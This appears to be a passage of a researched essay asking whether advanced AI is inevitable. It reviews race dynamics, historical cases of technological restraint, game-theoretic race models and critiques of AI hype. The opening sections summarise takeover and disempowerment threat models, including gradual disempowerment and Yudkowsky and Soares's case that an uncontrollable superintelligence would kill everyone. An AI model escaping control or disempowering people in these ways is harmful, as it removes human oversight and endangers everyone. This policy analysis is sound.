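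But the environment determines which variant spreads fastest, and people create most of the environment in which AI systems compete. Breeders used selection to make dogs tamer than wolves. Breaking the law is profitable only when the fines are smaller than the profits, a condition Hendrycks includes in one of his own examples. A government that raised the fines could therefore make the law-abiding agent more successful. Hendrycks accepts much of this, and his remedies include institutions that encourage cooperation, constraints on what AI agents may do, and more careful design of their motives. His argument works best as a forecast of what will happen if nobody changes the terms of competition. Changing those terms is much harder when states compete, because no court can reliably fine the winner.

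In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Consumers can buy coffee because firms need workers and pay them wages. Governments funded by taxes have a reason to educate taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI does most of the work, any state could end up in the same position. This argument does not assume that machines are selfish, or even that their abilities advance suddenly.

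At every stage somebody could refuse to hand a job over to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those who refuse to lose their place to those who don't. They also think remedies in one area cause weakness in another. For example, a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income restores people's spending power but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Part of the process is a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Merton described. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms and individuals stop investing in the skills for it. Fewer people can then do the task well, so employers need AI more than they otherwise would.

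The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario is technological determinism with some sociology added. In it, feedback between AI and society only makes matters worse, and people move towards catastrophe with little resistance. As examples of resistance, Jedlička cites the English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects regions to diverge, since the European Union has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and argues that people's expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

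Jedlička is right that a prediction of "global and permanent" disempowerment should account for organized resistance, but it is harder to show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they think a state with advanced AI could predict it and shut it down. Timing helps reconcile the two papers. Strikes and protests give people leverage while employers and governments still need them, so resistance has a better chance early in the process than late.

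### Disasters that people can still prevent

People who predict an AI catastrophe do not necessarily think it is unavoidable. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because nobody understands these systems well enough to give them safe aims. They therefore want an international ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they accept that some states might go ahead recklessly, so they call for monitoring and strict enforcement. They cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for checking compliance. They write that if world leaders came to see the danger, it would not be "actually unrealistic to stop this suicide race".

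Critics sometimes overlook that Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about what happens if superintelligence is built. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* attributes to them the belief that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines", but they would have no reason to campaign for a treaty to prevent it if they believed that. Yudkowsky has sounded more fatalistic at other times. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 he announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI do what people want. But someone can despair of solving the technical problem and still have some hope for a political solution. According to The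 Decoder, Yudkowsky said he would count the book a success if it helped to bring about an effective treaty, and called anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

Anyone who fully believed Yudkowsky and Soares's book would have no motive to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the winner would die with everyone else. A government that agreed with them would want to stop its rivals, not overtake them. Fear of AI leads to a race only when people think it is dangerous in other hands but manageable in their own, as the founders of some AI companies did.

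Amodei's position is nearly the opposite of theirs. In January 2026 he followed his hopeful 2024 essay with a much darker one, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It calls the coming transition "inevitable" but treats its outcome as open. Amodei writes that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or "considerably further out". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies include training models on a written statement of values, studying how models work internally, laws that require companies to be open about risks, and export controls.

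Yudkowsky and Soares think people can decide whether superintelligence arrives but could not survive it, whereas Amodei thinks it will arrive regardless and that people can influence what follows. His remedies allow companies to keep building AI, which suits his interests as the head of an AI company. They would look inadequate if a treaty could stop development altogether, so his case depends heavily on the claim that AI is inevitable. Later in 2026 he called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so he evidently thinks people can choose how fast the transition happens.

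### Warnings that suit the people who give them

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and presents them as threats. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. Doctorow says Mark Zuckerberg attracts investors by exaggerating how well his company can make people buy things. Critics who denounce the same technology as mind control endorse that exaggeration. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends the point to AI, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Vinsel also thinks hype misdirects research. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his complaint that scholars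 who deplore the harms of technology tend to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

O'Sullivan makes the fullest version of this criticism in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in *Noema*. He observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He argues that by warning of extinction, executives such as Sam Altman make themselves look like reluctant guardians who need vast amounts of capital and little interference. The warnings draw attention away from warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance and towards machines that don't exist. O'Sullivan also describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which investors invest because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping domestic companies. Other approaches to AI are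 then left short of people and funds, which makes the prediction of AGI look better than it was.

Some of O'Sullivan's evidence fits this account badly. He says that the guardian's role requires minimal regulation, but he also complains that American, British and European officials have concentrated on rules and institutions for the most advanced models. Companies might prefer distant rules to immediate ones, but that is a different claim, which he would need to support. He also argues that forecasters keep placing human-level AI five to twenty years away, near enough to attract money but too far off for them to be held accountable. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century failed. But Vinge knew of this objection in 1993 and gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Amodei's forecast of one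 to two years is also much shorter than the range O'Sullivan describes.

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. O'Sullivan's account of motives may explain why Altman talks about extinction, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut the industry down, or some of the people who have endorsed his book. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, also on the book's website, quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center. He doubts that the present course of AI will lead to extinction, but thinks the proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Evidence about whether the danger is real has to come from how AI systems behave, not from speakers' motives or endorsements.

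O'Sullivan is more persuasive about what executives add to their warnings. An executive who says only that AI is dangerous has given a reason for caution. The warning becomes a reason for speed only if the executive adds that somebody less responsible will build AI anyway. Then, in O'Sullivan's words, "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." The claim about rivals could be false even if the executive is right about the danger.

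## Whether advanced AI is inevitable

The history of other technologies offers evidence for and against the claim that somebody else will build advanced AI anyway. Inventors often arrive at the same invention at about the same time, and powerful states have forced new technologies on societies that had rejected them. But people have also left some very valuable technologies alone for decades.

### Inventions that several people make at once

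Alexander Graham Bell applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a competing design. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Robert Merton later counted 261 such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are studying the problem.

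Lists like these prove that independent discovery happens, but they don't show how often. Critics also attacked the 1922 list for being vague about when two ideas count as the same, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, reviews attempts to measure the rate. For a typical scientific paper, the chance that somebody else will publish the same idea first is only about 2–3%. If that chance is 3% every year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. But important problems attract more people, and if the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that science would still reach its main ideas after losing almost any scientist, but would miss many of the narrower ones. During the Cold War, for example, Soviet and American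 mathematicians worked for decades on rather different things.

Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or tried to build one. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. But Potter's sample comes from a list of inventions that changed history, so it excludes anything that people could have invented but didn't.

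Advanced AI is the kind of idea that should have many inventors, because everyone in the field knows how much it would matter and several rich companies are trying to build it. Heisenberg's point that individual discoverers are replaceable therefore applies to AI researchers, but it does not show that governments couldn't stop the work. Bell and Gray each needed little more than a workshop, but a company needs billions of dollars to train a leading AI model. The people who control that money influence what researchers work on, so whether Merton's condition about researchers' attention is met depends partly on their choices.

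### Competition that selects for powerful technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious argument in 2015 and restated it in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

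Dafoe's argument is about selection. A society can ignore a new technology for as long as its neighbours ignore it too. Once one neighbour adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or risk losing land, trade and people. Most leaders see this coming and adopt the technology before anybody attacks them, so the pressure is easy to miss in a study of a single decision. He thinks this explains why historians who study particular inventions find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen.

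Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the Japanese lost the technology, but the country did fall well behind in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

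The example supports Dafoe, but it also shows that a country protected by the sea could resist for two centuries. He accepts that military competition has declined since then, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still motivates governments. The theory predicts only that societies will adopt technologies that help them win. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed environmental selection above the military and economic kinds, because a society can defeat its rivals and still ruin the land it depends on. An AI system that its owners could not control might be a similar case. Competition would still push states towards such a system if their leaders wrongly believed they could control it.

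Dafoe also argues that once computing is cheap, so many people can afford to experiment that somebody will find out what works. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks, the technology underlying today's AI, are much older than computers cheap enough to make them useful. A breakthrough therefore has a window of time, which opens when people can afford the computing and closes some years later, when computing is so cheap that someone is almost bound to succeed. Knowledge also spreads as researchers publish their methods and change employers, so a permanent ban becomes harder to maintain every year. But the window, like Kurzweil's law, depends on how much people invest in computing.

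### Valuable technologies that people left alone

The research group AI Impacts has looked for "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases, and Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

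One case is nuclear power. Another is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of that amount, but climate scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

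Korzekwa thinks social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially where regulations backed them up. Regulators also had little reason to take risks, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something that would have gone well. Some of the restraint was self-reinforcing. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but showing this would require the experiments they oppose. But norms can weaken suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

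The main doubt, as Korzekwa recognises, is whether anybody was tempted. The world would gain trillions of dollars from a cooler climate, but no company could charge for it. The drug companies might not have earned much more from an earlier vaccine. Society can therefore give up a trillion dollars without any firm or government having turned down that sum.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) draws on a longer list, which includes genetically modified food, fracking and human cloning. Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. This is good evidence that lack of effort can delay a valuable technology by a decade, but because penicillin was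 eventually developed, it is poor evidence that such a delay can last for ever.

Grace also disputes that a rival's AI programme is always a reason to race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then supposes that building might destroy everything, which costs each player 10 units whoever built. If neither builds, both score 0. Otherwise a player can expect these results:

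| Chance that building ends in disaster | You build alone | Both build | Rival builds alone | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do the same as the rival |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Don't build, whatever the rival does |

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90% it is an assurance game, and above 90% neither player has a reason to build. Grace made up the numbers, so the thresholds are not evidence about real AI. But people who say that rivals will build AI whatever anyone does are assuming a prisoner's dilemma, and they need to defend that assumption. When neither player has a reason to build, players who know the risk will hold back without a treaty, which Grace compares to the whole world managing not to eat sand.

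### Four cases of restraint

Concorde, a supersonic airliner, could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner after a campaign about its cost, noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over American land, and the ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to lift it. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The restraint lasted half a century, but much of it was due to poor economics. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and only two airlines bought it. No country became weaker by doing without it.

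Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, is more tempting. It could spare families serious diseases, and some parents would pay for healthier or cleverer children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which dates from 2012, made it feasible for ordinary laboratories. Grace notes that scientists and governments in dozens of countries have held back, largely without explicit agreements, even though a country that went ahead might become more competitive. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, even though his work might have given China a lead. But this restraint is little more than a decade old, any national advantage would take a generation to appear, and many parents can avoid inherited disease by screening embryos instead.

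Nuclear power is the clearest case of people giving up large and immediate benefits. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, mostly because other power stations pollute the air. American opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last of them in 2023. Korzekwa estimates that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Reactors had been getting cheaper as engineers gained experience, but from about 1970 companies built fewer of them and so learned less. Restraint has lasted for decades in some countries, while France, which borders Italy and Germany, built dozens of reactors. Its neighbours could tolerate this because they had other sources of electricity and French reactors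 did not threaten them.

Biological weapons are a harder test, because one state's weapons do threaten others. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened a treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could break it almost at once and hide the violation for about 20 years. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

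The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a signed treaty gives little assurance when nobody can check compliance. It also counts against the idea that if one country cheats, the others have to follow. From at least 1979, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, but they did not restart their own programme. The United States could hold back because it had nuclear weapons and had never thought biological weapons very useful in battle.

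### How AI compares

Advanced AI resembles nuclear power more than gene editing in that it requires scarce equipment and large facilities. Most of the advanced chips for training AI come from a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government could find such a data centre from satellite pictures or electricity records more easily than it could find an embryologist working with a microscope. Finding out what the data centre was doing would be harder. As AI Impacts points out, inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a building full of chips might be training a new AI model or updating a search engine. Biopreparat exploited a similar ambiguity, since a factory that grows microbes for vaccines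 can also grow them for weapons.

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that people gave up is commercial demand. Companies can sell AI by subscription and use it to cut their wage bills, whereas nobody could sell the cooler climate that geoengineering might produce. Geoengineering also had few researchers when it became taboo, while many thousands of people have built careers on AI. The main doubt about the AI Impacts cases is that perhaps nobody was really tempted by those technologies. Because the temptation to build AI is strong, that doubt is a reason to expect restraint on AI to be harder.

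Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also weakens control, because anyone can copy them and no law can recall the copies. A ban on abilities that such models already have would be close to useless. A limit on training more powerful models could still work, because downloading a model doesn't give people the chips to train its successor. But as methods improve and computing gets cheaper, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips, so a government would have to keep tightening the limit to get the same effect.

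Partial restraint might also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much waste. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough to prevent the danger, since dozens of countries still use nuclear power. It would still delay the danger, which has some value if people use the time well.

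### What forecasters assume about history

Past cases alone cannot settle whether advanced AI is inevitable, because people disagree about how far AI will follow past patterns. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that this disagreement is less about AI than about how people see history. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect continued progress to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress speeds up, stays steady or slows down.

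Ray Kurzweil predicts exponential growth, while the forecaster Theodore Modis thinks growth under competition follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential curve and then levels off. Early data can fit both shapes. Modis is no more reliable a guide than Kurzweil. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but by the time of the paper it had reached 92% in the United States. Surveys of experts are not a reliable guide either. Nick Bostrom used them in 2014 to estimate that human-level AI would arrive around mid-century, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the polls, where many would already have taken the idea seriously.

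Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that anyone who thinks AGI is near must also believe that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Steady progress would also get there if AGI were close enough. AGI is defined by the tasks it can do, so no one has to settle what intelligence really is, and AI's rapid improvement since January 2025 has made it harder to doubt that AI could do those tasks. Their argument works better against the claim that AGI is certain. They also suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They present this as a conclusion about incentives and do not test it against the decisions of any company or state.

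Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument against determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to Jette's *Is Resistance Futile?*, they think AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet but will spread at a similar pace. Workers have to learn new skills, and organisations have to change their routines and satisfy regulators. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines, which took decades.

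Critics object that AI can change a great deal before most organisations adopt it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a company first uses AI to speed up its own AI research, where it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks. Consumers have also taken up chatbots much faster than earlier generations took up electricity. These are good objections to a forecast of slow progress in AI's abilities, but weaker ones to a forecast of slow change in medicine or law, where somebody still has to accept responsibility for mistakes. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI spreads, their argument gives little reason to think that nobody will build very capable systems.

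### Which claims hold up

The claim that advanced AI will arrive has the most support. The goal is well known, many teams are pursuing it, costs are falling, and whoever succeeds expects to profit. If research continues at close to its present scale, advanced AI is very likely to arrive. Governments could in principle stop the research, but they would need a worldwide ban that became stricter as computing became cheaper. The people involved in the four cases achieved nothing so demanding, but they also didn't believe that a single failure could kill everyone.

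The date when advanced AI arrives is not inevitable. Nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin until eleven years after its discovery, and regulation raised the cost of nuclear reactors for decades. A forecast that AGI is a year or two away may well be correct at the current rate of spending, but it depends as much on what people will do as on what machines can do, and it would change if people spent less.

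The evidence that AI must take its present form is thin. The inventors Potter describes often arrived at similar designs because they had the same materials and the same problem, which suggests that today's large general models are not an accident. But Clancy finds much less duplication in the details of science than in its main ideas, and Maas, in *No True Scotland*, collects examples of premodern societies that followed surprisingly different technological paths. Modern companies copy one another far more quickly than those societies could, so they may have fewer paths to choose from. They can still decide whether to publish a model's weights and whether to build a narrow system for a particular job.

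AI's social effects are the least settled of all. Dafoe's theory suggests that states will adopt AI where it makes them stronger, which leaves much undecided about its use in schools, hospitals and workplaces. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, gives the example of smartphones. Americans treated them as a fact of life, but school districts began to ban them after evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers' mental health. Such bans change how smartphones affect children without eliminating the phones themselves.

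Whether restraint by one actor is futile depends on who the actor is. An engineer who resigns will hardly delay AI. If a leading company stopped, its closest competitors would catch up and the delay would last about as long as its lead. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips could do much more, since it can slow other countries as well as its own companies. How much time the United States could gain by slowing its own companies without losing its lead depends mainly on how far behind China is.

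## When belief in a race creates the race

A government that slows its AI companies has to guess whether its rivals will do the same, and the rivals have to make the same guess about it. Public talk of a race influences these guesses. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assess the dangers of an actual race separately from those of the race narrative, the public story that a race is under way and must be won, whether or not it is true. The dangers include cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. The paper also describes real changes behind the talk, with research groups competing for a small pool of talented people and China announcing ambitious goals to lead the world in AI.

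A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that countries should worry less about falling behind than about everyone rushing out unsafe systems because they believe they are in a race. This can be right only if countries would hold back when they expected others to do the same. If they would race anyway, changing their beliefs would make little difference.

### How belief can decide the outcome

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or to pace their AI development. The table gives the value of each result to one government, and the other faces the same choice.

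| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth 3, a little less than the 4 from pacing together, because a hurried system may fail and a frightened rival may retaliate. Racing is worth 2 if the rival races too. Pacing alone is worth 0, the worst outcome, because the rival gets ahead. If the chance that the rival races is *q*, pacing is worth 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 4*q*, on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Racing is therefore better when *q* is above one third.

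If each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will race, pacing has an expected value of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both pace. If alarming speeches on both sides raise that estimate to 40%, the values become 2.4 for pacing and 2.6 for racing. Both then race, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4, although neither has changed its aims. Each can point to the other's programme as proof that it was right to worry, which is what Merton meant by a "reign of error".

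This is an assurance game. A government in one may race even if it thinks its rival is peaceful, because it expects the rival to race out of fear. Scholars of international relations call the wider problem a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

A small change in the numbers makes belief irrelevant. If racing alone is worth 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5 − 3*q*, which is more than the 4 − 4*q* from not racing for every possible value of *q*. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Even a trustworthy promise from the rival not to race would not help, since racing would still be the better choice if the rival kept its word. People who talk about a race in these conditions are describing one that would exist anyway.

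Talk can also change what people think the prize is worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is a claim about the value of winning, not a prediction about China. Leaders who accept it may come to value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, and that belief would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. If speeches about the horror of losing lower the value of pacing alone from 0 to −4, the game is still an assurance game, but racing becomes the better choice once *q* is above one seventh.

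In some games, both sides would prefer to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who are careless in a round earn 2 each, while two who are careful earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But carelessness also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 each, and two careless ones can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. The careless players are worse off only if the risk is above 9/68, or about 13%. People who think AI is fairly safe may believe they are in a game like this, and they would race for the benefits whatever they expected a rival to do.

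### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real developers can do more than race or hold back, because they can also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice. It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
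- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

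Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose all of them choose the same *s*, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

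*s* = µ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for even the largest difference in skill, and their formulas give these chances of disaster:

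| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity never makes the race safer, because enmity is the only reason to cut corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

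More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does one that learns a rival is close behind and feels pressed to hurry. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. With moderate enmity, the danger in the table is lower when everyone's capability is public. But if µ is 2 and two teams are completely hostile, the risk is 33% when they know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

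Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always builds AI, so their model cannot show whether AI is inevitable. For each set of conditions, they find a single equilibrium, in which teams correctly anticipate how their rivals behave. A false rumour that a rival is racing therefore could not start a race in this model. Rhetoric could still make the race more dangerous by increasing enmity. If two teams know nothing about capability and speeches raise their enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

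### Close races and desperate laggards

In that model the state with the highest score always wins, but research usually involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck with a number, *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose score is *d* higher than its only rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). If *d* is 0.5, the leading state has a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. In a less decisive race, cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning only a little, so states mostly prefer to be careful.

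This changes what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowledge. When two states learn each other's strength, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only when a race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, with strong enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches 6. Anyone arguing for keeping AI progress secret from rivals would therefore need evidence that a small lead settles the race.

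Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and spending on the Manhattan Project grew to 0.4% of national income. The timing fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased spending anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, which is more direct evidence that beliefs about Germany mattered.

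*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also lets states wait. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy nothing and keep learning. The paper compares a state that has fallen behind to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level may win honestly, but one who is slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. In the model, when enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, the risk of disaster therefore falls if that state catches up. When enmity is lower or the trailing state is very weak, catching up raises the risk.

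They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, a leading state faces a laggard. Both deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make both states reckless. Larger improvements would still be worthwhile, because a technology that is safe enough does little harm even when states rush.

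Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues sometimes find several equilibria under the same conditions. When the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, states avoid the riskier choice if and only if they expect their rival to avoid it, as in the assurance game. When the temptation is very strong or very weak, expectations make no difference. Stafford and colleagues report the safest equilibrium in each case, so their figures apply to states that trust each other, and suspicious states could do worse.

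### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans began to fear that it was also ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leaders hoped that a United States convinced it was far behind would give up the contest and accept their demands. It built missiles instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give these figures:

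| | Intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Soviet missiles by 1959, in the US Air Force's estimate | Hundreds |
| Soviet missiles in 1961 | 4 |
| American missiles in 1961 | 40 |
| American missiles by 1965 | More than 1,000 |

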